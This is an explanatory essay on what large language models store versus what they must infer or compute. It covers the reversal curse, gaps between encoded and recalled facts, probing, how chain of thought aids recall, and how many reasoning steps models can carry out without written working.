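# Knowledge Implied by Training Data and Knowledge That Requires New Computation

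## Four kinds of answer a model might be asked for

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of text, its training data, and then writes text in reply to questions and instructions. The training data determines the answers to far more questions than the model can answer. Sometimes the answer was in the text, but the model did not retain it or does not produce it when asked. In many other cases, the answer has to be worked out from the text. The rules of chess, the axioms of arithmetic and the definitions in a mathematics textbook determine the answers to endless questions that nobody has worked out, so a model that has these premises from its training may still lack the answers.

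### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights are set mainly in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of development. The network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text across the whole collection, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each wrong prediction. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The finished model does not include the text, so anything it retains is stored in the weights.

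To write one word, or a fragment of one, the network makes a forward pass, which runs the text so far through a fixed number of layers of computation and produces a probability for each possible next fragment. The number of layers is the same whether the question is the capital of France or an open problem in number theory, so a single pass cannot take longer on a harder question.

A model gets around this limit by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text it produces before its answer. Each fragment it writes becomes input to the next pass, so a page of working gives the model hundreds of extra passes and a place to store partial results. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then explained away the clues that did not fit. A model with one checked a pencil, a candle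 and coffee beans against each line and picked the beans. The computation a system uses while answering, rather than during training, is called test-time compute. It can range from one forward pass to many copies of a model working for hours.

Fine-tuning is further training, after pretraining, on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Like pretraining, it changes the weights, but usually only a little. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it already has, by rewording the prompt, by fine-tuning, or by reading the intermediate numbers inside the network during a forward pass. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* uses the word for surfacing abilities that lie dormant until someone finds the right prompt or fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning run might bring out an ability the model already had or teach it a new one, and it takes a separate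 argument to tell which has happened.

### Stored, a few steps away, not yet computed, or not there

An answer is "determined" if the facts, rules or axioms in the training data fix it, whether or not anyone has worked it out. Determined answers differ in how much work remains to derive them.

A stored answer needs almost no new computation, because the weights already encode it. But a model can encode a fact and still fail to answer a question about it. In an example from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a model may correctly say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig there. The paper therefore counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a setting that resembles the original passage. The test excludes chain of thought, because a model with room to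 reason might guess the answer or work it out from other facts.

In a short inference, the model works out the answer from other facts. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" To answer, the model has to combine the fact that Steven Spielberg directed the film with the fact that he was born in 1946. The paper measures such questions in hops, the number of facts that go into the answer. It excludes questions that a model could answer without combining facts, such as those where the first and last items in the chain are directly linked, because a stored answer could then be mistaken for an inference.

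Some answers are determined by what is already known but aren't recorded anywhere until someone works them out. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the distribution of the prime numbers in 1859, and mathematicians failed to prove it for more than 160 years, as Yates (2026) recounts in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several proof-checkers a day later. The axioms and definitions behind the proof had been in textbooks for about a century, but no prompt could have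 made an older model recall the proof, because it did not yet exist.

Some answers require new computation, meaning search, proof or simulation that has to happen before the answer exists anywhere in the model or its output. Most cases are easier than the Riemann hypothesis. The product of two random thirty-digit numbers almost certainly appears on no web page, so a model that gives it correctly has done the multiplication. No sharp line separates a short inference from a small new computation. A two-step inference is clearly not new computation and a search through thousands of possibilities clearly is, but for cases in between, the number of steps matters more than the label.

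An undetermined answer is one that the data leaves open. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. A birthday can't be worked out from other facts about a person, so if no document in the data gives the date, more computation won't help. A model trained on that paper can learn that the date is in autumn, but that still leaves about ninety possible dates.

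Kalai and colleagues treat computationally hard questions as a separate source of error, and their example is a request to decrypt a message. With a public-key cipher, the published key and the encrypted text together determine the message. An honest model would reply that it does not know, as it would for the birthday, but the remedies differ. The model could learn the birthday from another document, whereas recovering the message takes computation, and with a good cipher it takes more than anyone can carry out in practice.

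The kind of answer can also change over time. A model trained on text from December 2026 can store the fact that the Riemann hypothesis is true, though it may be unable to outline the proof.

### What it means for data to imply an answer

When people say that data "implies" an answer, they can mean at least three things, and they tend to switch between these meanings when arguing about what models could know.

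The strictest kind is logical deduction from stated premises, where the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, if one document lists Ada as a founder of a club and another records that every founder had died by 1990, then Ada had died by 1990.

The next kind of answer is fixed by stated rules. The rules of chess, for example, determine the value of any position, meaning whether White can force a win, Black can, or each side can hold the other to a draw. One could write the rules as axioms and the value as a theorem, so in principle this is deduction again. It is listed separately because no document contains anything that looks like a premise for "White wins from here", and the only general way to find out is to search. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) notes that one can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White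 has a forced win from the opening position, and estimates that perfect play would take something like 10^60 steps. A computer doing 10^18 steps a second would need more than 10^24 times the present age of the universe.

A program can learn a great deal from a game's rules without solving the game. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a game-playing program that started from the rules alone, with no human games, and reached superhuman strength. It did so by using computation to play against itself, but the value of the opening position was still unproved afterward.

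The loosest sense is inductive support, where the data makes an answer likely but not certain. The strongest chess programs draw most of their games against each other, which is decent evidence that perfect play from the opening position ends in a draw. The Riemann hypothesis, which places all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function on a single line, also had inductive support before the proof, because mathematicians had computed trillions of these zeros without finding one off the line. Further evidence can overturn an inductive conclusion but not a deduction. In both examples the answer was determined all along, and the evidence was a substitute for working it out that took less effort. Where there is only inductive support, as when guessing a stranger's birthday from the months in which most people are born, the answer is undetermined however good the guess.

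In mathematics, the strict sense of "implied" is nearly useless on its own, because theorems follow from the axioms alone. A single page listing the usual axioms of set theory and the rules of inference implies every theorem those axioms can prove, including the Riemann hypothesis if it is one of them. Adding the rest of the world's mathematical libraries to the training data would not add any theorems to that set, but it would supply lemmas, techniques and worked examples that make proofs shorter to reach. The claim that the training data implied a proof therefore becomes informative when it specifies how many steps the proof takes, by what method, and from which results it starts.

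Finzi and colleagues describe the same difficulty in information theory. By classical measures, a deterministic process cannot meaningfully increase information, yet mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without outside information. Finzi and colleagues address this by measuring information relative to an observer with limited computing power. Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the problem of logical omniscience, because standard formal accounts of knowledge imply that everyone knows all the consequences of what they know.

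Mathematics has undetermined answers too. According to the continuum hypothesis, no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed that the usual axioms, if consistent, do not refute it, and Paul Cohen showed that they do not prove it. Further thought cannot settle it from those axioms, though a new axiom might. Aaronson recalls that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no mechanical procedure can sort every statement into provable, disprovable and undecidable. Until November 2026 nobody had ruled out that the Riemann hypothesis was undecidable. For an open problem, then, it may be unclear whether more computation would help.

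### One multiplication or twelve divisions

An example that Aaronson takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker shows how much depends on the way a question is phrased. One multiplication settles whether 43 × 37 equals 1591, and there is a shortcut: (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9 = 1591.

A model might instead be asked for the prime factors of 1591. The schoolbook method, trial division, tries one prime after another until one divides the number evenly. It is enough to try primes up to the square root of 1591, which is a little under 40, because two larger factors would multiply to more than 1591. Those primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29, 31 and 37. The first eleven all leave a remainder, and dividing by 37 gives exactly 43. Finding the factors this way takes twelve divisions, while multiplying 37 by 43 takes one multiplication, but both establish that 1591 = 37 × 43.

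For a model that has memorised the factorisation of 1591, the factors are a stored answer. A model that is equally good at arithmetic but hasn't memorised the factorisation needs a small new computation, which it could write out line by line in a chain of thought. The amount of computation also depends on the method. Anyone who notices that 1591 is 9 less than 1600 can write it as 40² − 3² and get the factors 40 − 3 and 40 + 3 without trial division.

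A computer can do twelve steps almost instantly. But as the numbers get longer, the gap in computing time between multiplying and factoring by the best known classical methods grows so fast that much of modern cryptography relies on it.

### Why anyone asked

Developers steer their models largely by having people rate answers and reinforcing the highly rated ones in training. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. A system that exceeds human ability might write a million lines of code that no reviewer can follow. Several proposals for supervising such a system assume that it already has the right answers and that the supervisor only has to extract them.

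The best-known version comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023). Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor. To study it without a superhuman system, the researchers used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the system the human has to oversee.

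They expect it to work because the supervisor need not teach anything new and only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows". They argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have a sense of whether the code does what the user asked. Later work keeps this premise. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models (2025)* assumes that pretrained models have already learned strong capabilities, and tries to elicit them without human labels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization (2026)* describes the original hypothesis as one about eliciting latent knowledge, in which the supervisor adds no wholly new capability.

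The premise has some support. *Continually self-improving AI (2026)* reports that a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples matched o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. That is too few examples to teach reasoning from scratch, so the model presumably already had the ability. The work also argues that later training cannot elicit a capability that pretraining did not supply.

But that claim is about capabilities, and a model can have a capability without having a particular answer. A model may be very good at proving theorems and lack the proof of the one in front of it, just as someone who can divide may not know the factors of 1591. Burns and colleagues warn that superhuman knowledge "might be more latent" than the human-level knowledge in their tests, and "latent" can describe either an answer that is stored in the weights but hard to reach or one that nobody has computed. Better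 prompts or better labels could be enough to get a stored answer. If the answer hasn't been computed, good labels might get the model to start working it out, but it would still have to do the computation.

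## Stored answers that some questions fail to bring out

A model may give a stored answer in response to one question but not another. The same is true of people and reference books. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized the reverse phone book, which has the same listings as an ordinary phone book but sorts them by number. A hacker who had only a number could use it to find the owner's name in seconds. The ordinary book also contains the name, but finding it could mean reading hundreds of pages. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) conclude from this example that explaining what people can do with their information requires specifying both the information and the conditions under which they can access it.

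### Access tables

Elga and Rayo's main example is Jack, who rarely sees Beatrice Ogden, his neighbour in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. When asked who lives in 23-H, he groans, insists that he knows, and can't produce the name. A plain list of Jack's beliefs can't represent this difference. If the list includes "the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden", he should be able to answer both questions, and if it doesn't, he should be able to answer neither.

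Elga and Rayo replace the list with an access table. Each row pairs an access condition (which they call an "elicitation condition") with the information the person can use immediately under that condition.

| Access condition | What Jack can use at once |
|---|---|
| Someone gives him a name and asks for the apartment | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
| Someone gives him an apartment and asks for the name | Nothing relevant |

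The table also fits a word puzzle that asks for an English word ending in "MT". Many people need a while to find "dreamt", though they have long known the word and how to spell it. On Elga and Rayo's account, solving the puzzle adds no information. It lets people use what they already knew about spelling a given word to find a word from its ending. Elga and Rayo credit the original puzzle to the philosopher Lawrence Powers, who used the word "deny" in a 1978 paper, *Knowledge by Deduction*. Whether the same account can explain longer deductions, such as the proof of a theorem, is more contested.

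Rows can also differ in how the person gives the answer. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with brain damage who cannot say at what angle a slot is cut, or hold a card at the matching angle, but who posts the card through the slot without error. The rows must not be too specific, though, because a table with a separate row for every possible question would list behaviour without explaining it.

An access table does not show how a person comes by the information. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison from the logician Rohit Parikh, in which a customer who wants a book quickly may not care whether it comes from a warehouse or is printed on demand. The difference can be ignored when predicting behaviour, but it matters when finding out what a language model has stored, because a model that assembles a plausible answer on the spot can look just like one that retrieves a stored answer.

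### The reversal curse

Language models have a problem much like Jack's. After training on sentences of the form "A is B", a model often cannot answer a question that starts from B and asks for A. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Reversal Curse* with invented celebrities, who could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all with the name first or all with the description first.

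After training on descriptions followed by names, the largest GPT-3 model got 96.7% of questions right when they gave the description and asked for the name, but 0.1% when they gave the name and asked for the description. After training on names followed by descriptions, it got 50.0% right in the same order and 0.0% in the reverse order. In that reverse test, training had not made the right name more probable than a random one from the dataset. Bigger models, more data, and other facts that appeared in both orders did not help.

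A model such as GPT-4 easily infers "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, but it cannot make this inference when "A is B" appeared only in its training data.

The usual explanation is that ordinary pretraining teaches a model to predict later words from earlier ones, so a sentence that begins with Daphne Barrington trains it to get from her name to her film but not from the film to her name. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this by comparing two model families. GLM, whose pretraining includes filling gaps in a text using the words on both sides, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama, which only predicts forwards, scored 0%. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

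More ordinary text does not fix the reversal curse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out that word frequencies are very uneven, so even in trillions of words many facts appear rarely, and perhaps in only one order. They propose training on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping chosen pieces such as names intact, so that the model also sees each fact in the opposite order.

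Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Tom Cruise when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. With ten attempts at each question, it identified a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, and when given those parents it named the child 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the results with invented celebrities, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and the company may have trained the model to withhold personal information.

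### How much models store and how much they recall

To measure how many stored facts models can use, Calderon and colleagues wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They asked 13 models from Google and OpenAI each question eight times, with and without a chain of thought.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. To test whether a model has encoded it, the researchers give the model the Wikipedia passage up to just before Paterson's name. The model then either continues the sentence or answers a question placed after the passage, without writing a chain of thought. It passes if more than half of its gradable answers to either task are right.

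The recall test leaves out the passage. Two questions follow the order of the original text and ask for the bassist, and two reverse that order and ask for the band. A model counts as knowing the fact only if it answers each of the four questions correctly more than half the time. A fact that passes both tests counts as recalled, either directly or only with a chain of thought. The shares for two leading models of the time were as follows.

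| Share of facts | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 98.1% | 95.3% |
| Encoded and recalled directly | 72.2% | 61.6% |
| Encoded and recalled only with a chain of thought | 14.9% | 21.5% |
| Encoded and not recalled either way | 10.9% | 12.2% |

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as "encoded" with at least one success out of two, but as "known" only with four out of four. GPT-5 passed both forward questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. Counting only the forward questions would cut the recall failures by about half, to roughly 17% of encoded facts.

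Model size affects encoding more than recall. Among Google's open Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the smallest to 23% in the largest, while the share that was encoded but could not be recalled even with a chain of thought rose from 13% to 32%. A fact's rarity mainly affects whether a model can recall it. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited, but it directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones.

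Calderon and colleagues ran 104 comparisons between questions that reused Wikipedia's phrases and questions in everyday language, and found no significant difference in any of them. An access table for these models would therefore need rows for the direction of the question, the amount of surrounding text and whether the model can write before answering. For facts like these, it would not need a row for each phrasing.

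When the models picked from four options, reverse questions were no harder than forward ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

The result has a simpler explanation. When "Love and Money" is one of the options, the model can go from the band to its bassist, the direction it learned, and check whether the name matches. Similarly, someone with a phone number and four candidate names can find the owner in an ordinary phone book by looking up each name. Recognizing the right answer therefore shows that the weights store the fact in at least one direction, but not necessarily in reverse.

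### Remembering or guessing

The encoding test gives the model about 100 words of context before the missing word, so a well-read guesser might fill it in without having seen the fact. For example, someone who knew the Glasgow music scene of 1985 could probably suggest a few bassists for Love and Money.

Calderon and colleagues used a model to screen out completions that were trivial or easy to guess, and they found encoding still nearly complete in the leading models when they required 99% correct answers instead of a majority. The smallest Gemma model received the same passages and passed the test on only 14.3% of the facts, so the passages and a basic command of English give away few answers. A larger model could still guess better than a small one, since it has more related facts to guess from. A more direct control would use passages about events after the model's training ended, or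 about invented bands described in Wikipedia's style. The model cannot have stored those answers, so its success rate there would measure guessing.

Picking one name out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, or 20 yes-or-no answers. If the passage narrows the field to eight people, the weights need to supply only three bits. Choosing among four options takes two. A model that stores only a few bits about the fact could therefore pass both tests but fail when asked the question without the passage or the options. In that case the fact would be only partly stored, rather than fully stored but hard to find.

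In models trained to reason before answering, a chain of thought recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, against 5–20% of those that were not encoded. Calculated from the table, the shares of encoded facts recovered were about 58% for Gemini 3 Pro and 64% for GPT-5. Because a chain of thought adds no outside information, whatever singled out the right answer in those cases was already in the weights.

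The model might still have stored only other facts and inferred the answer from them. Calderon and colleagues think this unlikely, because each question asks for a single fact and needs no chain of deductions. The contrast with facts that were not encoded supports them only partly, as they acknowledge, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. There were also few such facts, about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro, of which a chain of thought recovered about six. The facts that may have only a partial record are the 11–12% that the two models encoded but never recalled.

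### Right answers that a model ranks first and never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored facts without supplying a passage. They asked three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, about 1,700 questions on four subjects where the answers are hard to guess: spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model answered each question a thousand times, and the researchers added the correct answer to the set if it was missing.

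They then scored every candidate answer in two ways. External scores use only the probabilities that the model assigns to words, such as the probability of giving that answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether it is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers inside the network as it processes a question and a candidate answer. The researchers trained the probe on other questions so that it could not learn the tested facts. They measured knowledge as the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scored higher.

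One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers shown were right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's probability of giving each answer favoured BMW and ranked the right answer higher in three of the eight pairs, while the probe ranked it higher in all eight. The model never answered "Volvo Buses" in a thousand attempts.

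The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four subjects. The average gap was 40%, but it was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. In 7.2% of questions, the model also gave that answer a probability below 1%.

Luck can explain a little of this. The models missed all thousand times on 56% of questions, and the probe ranked the right answer first in about one in six of those. A random ranking would do as well if the typical question had drawn five different wrong answers, but a thousand guesses at an obscure person's spouse probably include many more. More importantly, the probe, like a multiple-choice question, only helps when the correct answer is among the options. Choosing the probe's top-ranked answer from a thousand attempts raised average accuracy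 from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, but the models often failed to produce it.

### Why thinking helps when there is nothing to deduce

A chain of thought clearly helps with arithmetic, but it is less clear how it could help with a question like "Who was the bassist?" *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so the same weights answered in both cases. Even with 100 attempts at each question, the models found the right answer to more questions with reasoning on. Questions that a benchmark had labelled as needing several steps did not benefit more than simple ones.

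Some of the gain comes from extra computation alone. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original text. This filler adds no information, but it gives the network extra forward passes. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9%, so the filler came close on a single attempt, but it never matched ordinary reasoning across many attempts. A single copy of the phrase helped less. On the first set of questions, filler beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

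The rest of the gain comes from recalling related facts. With reasoning off, the model incorrectly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. The researchers removed the fact that revealed the answer from this reasoning and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning off. It again answered Birendra. When they replaced the facts with filler of the same length, it gave the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, a short list of recalled facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning over many attempts.

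This fits the access-table picture well. The encoding test gives the model a passage that resembles the one it trained on. In a chain of thought, the model writes a rough substitute for that passage itself, which moves it from an access condition where it can't reach the answer to one where it can.

The facts a model states in its chain of thought can be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked these facts with a search engine. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of the chains with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions inflate this gap because they produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

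Training can also improve this kind of recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions, rewarding correct answers without prescribing how it should reason. Its score on unseen trivia questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. It also improved on other question sets, though only from 3.5% to 4.1% on the hardest. Its chains of thought grew slightly longer, from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and did not look more logical, but the trained model often reached the right answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt suggest that good reasoning for recall is whatever brings the memory out, whether or not a person could follow it.

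Reversal remains hard even for a model trained to reason about what it has learned. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, taught Gemini 2.5 Flash new facts, including the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues, and then trained it to reason about them. On facts that it could reach only by direct reversal, the model did well above chance but much worse than a model with the training documents in its prompt. Its chains of thought tested guesses rather than reversing the fact. The model proposed a name, recalled the description that went with it, compared that with the question, and tried another name if they didn't match. It often misjudged the match, and it could propose the invented names only because the researchers had trained it to produce them. The method is like finding the owner of a phone number by looking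 up one name after another in a phone book, so the work grows with the number of names.

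## Answers a few steps away from stored facts

A model may recall each of two facts and still fail a question that needs both. For example, answering "Where was the author of *The Master and Margarita* born?" requires combining the stored facts that Mikhail Bulgakov wrote the novel and that he was born in Kyiv. The training data may never state that the novel's author was born in Kyiv, but this follows from the two facts in one short inference.

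### Two lookups in one forward pass

The model has to identify the novel's author before it can look up the author's birthplace. A model that skips this step would probably guess Moscow, where most of the novel takes place.

With a chain of thought, the model can write "Mikhail Bulgakov" first and look up his birthplace in a later pass. A model that has to answer at once must do both lookups in a single pass. Each layer adds to the numbers that earlier layers produced, so results move only from lower layers to higher ones. The early or middle layers have to turn the title into a pattern of numbers that stands for Bulgakov, and a later layer has to turn that pattern into Kyiv. If the network stores Bulgakov's birthplace in layer 10 but doesn't identify him until layer 15, it can't use the fact in that pass because layer 10 has already run. Real networks spread a fact over several layers, so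 this picture is simplified, but it explains why writing the name down helps. Each new word starts at the first layer, so layer 10 runs again with the name available.

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) looked for the two lookups inside networks, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The researchers tested whether mentioning the song made the network recall Stevie Wonder internally, and whether stronger recall of Wonder made it use more of what it had stored about his mother. The two-step route appeared in more than 80% of prompts for some kinds of question, but on average the evidence was strong only for the first lookup. Larger models were better at the first lookup but not at the second, which would fit with the second often coming too late.

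Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how much sequential work fits into a pass. They break the network's arithmetic into elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, and find the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. The length of that chain is the depth. Operations that can run at the same time count once, so adding four numbers has depth two, because a computer can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums.

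For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the depth is at most 4,490 operations in the version with 1 billion weights and 11,662 in the version with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times the weights but only about 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the prompt adds only 20 operations to the larger model's limit. These limits count elementary operations, and looking up one fact takes a great many of them, so the limits can't be converted directly into a number of facts.

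A network can also avoid depth by memorising answers. A model that has stored "the author of *The Master and Margarita* was born in Kyiv" as a single fact needs only one lookup. In principle, a large enough table of questions and answers can replace any computation, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out such tables by limiting the size of the circuits they count.

### Was this person born in an even year?

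Outside researchers usually can't tell whether a commercial model combined two facts or memorised the combination, because they can't search its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem in *Physics of Language Models* by training small 12-layer networks from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city.

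In the main experiments, the training data included five biographies of each person, with different wording and sentence order. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on questions about some of these people and tested them on questions about others. The networks could therefore answer correctly only by applying a rule they had learned on other people to facts from the biographies.

Answering "Was Anya Briar Forger born in an even year?" takes two steps, recalling 1996 and working out that it is even. Recalling the year can itself be difficult. A network trained on biographies that always put the month and day before the year could give the full birth date correctly but fail when asked only for the year, because it needed to write the month and day before it could produce the year. Likewise, when the biographies always named the employer before its city, a network could answer "which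 company and where" but often failed on "where and which company".

For the second step, Allen-Zhu and Li used birth months and majors, which the networks recalled almost perfectly. They ranked 100 majors arbitrarily so that they could ask which of two people had the higher-ranked major. The table shows the share of correct answers after fine-tuning on questions about 50,000 people, for networks that answered immediately and for networks that first wrote the relevant fact, such as "October".

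| Question | Guessing | Answer at once | Write the fact first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was one person born in a later month than another? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Does one person's major rank above another's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| By how many places do the two majors differ? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

Reaching 95.3% on even months took far more training than the rule should need, since it only sorts twelve months into two groups. A network that answered immediately reached only 75.9% after training on questions about 10,000 people. Accuracy at comparing majors was barely above chance even after 2.5 million training examples.

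Writing the fact first removed almost all the difficulty. In one run, the network wrote the right month 91.0% of the time. It then scored 94.2% on whether the month was even or odd, close to the 95.5% it would have scored by making no even-odd mistakes on the correct months and guessing on the rest. However, networks that had seen the written step in half of their training examples still did badly on majors when they had to answer without it.

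When the biographies began with the person's name, accuracy on inverse search, such as naming the person born on a given date in a given city, stayed near 0%, an example of the reversal curse.

Allen-Zhu and Li found the same gap in GPT-4, which gave the right birthday for 99% of 4,779 celebrities on Wikipedia but was right only 50.7% of the time about whether they were born in an even month. GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two small numbers was even without writing out the sum, so judging evenness was not the problem. It also ordered 81.6% of all celebrity pairs correctly by birth date, but only 52.3% of pairs born between 1900 and 1910. Knowing roughly when people lived is enough to order a medieval king and a film star, but ordering two people born in the same decade requires their actual birth dates.

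The 2025 version reports that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 still failed the same simple questions, and suggests that the limits may be inherent to generative language models and hard to overcome by scaling. That prediction has not held up well for questions that combine a few well-known facts.

### How many steps current models manage

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions that combine facts they already know, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The models had to answer immediately. Greenblatt chose unrelated facts so that models were unlikely to have seen the combinations, and made sure there were enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time.

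GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions right and 3.9% of three-step ones. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. No model did clearly better than chance on four-step questions. The Gemini figures are less certain because the model's reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt wrote the start of the answer for the model and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unseen.

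Greenblatt got the best scores by adding a count from 1 to 300 after the question in the prompt. This raised Gemini 3 Pro from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step ones. The count is filler, like the repeated "Let me think." in the recall experiments. It gives the network more room to run lookups in parallel, but it cannot carry a result from a late layer back to an early one the way a written name can. Some of the gain might instead come from the model treating the longer prompt as a cue to try harder, and the scores alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

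Models combine facts more easily when they can look them up in parallel than when one lookup depends on the result of another. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. The network can find both numbers in the same layers and then add them. When the question also asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, the model had to finish the addition before the last lookup, and the scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%.

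Recalling the facts is a large part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the question and tables, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-step and three-step questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-step ones.

The range widened again with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, Rohan Subramani asked it and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 24 questions with no reasoning allowed. The questions in one group all ended with the same steps: find the inventor a capital city's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The capital was always Belgrade, but the questions differed in how much work it took to identify it.

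| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "Einstein's birth city" in place of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when at least one fact is fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The test was small and informal, with 20 to 50 attempts at each question, but Subramani invented many of the questions, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the results. Subramani also reports that early measurements on competition mathematics suggested that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve problems that take people about 30 minutes, compared with two or three minutes for earlier models.

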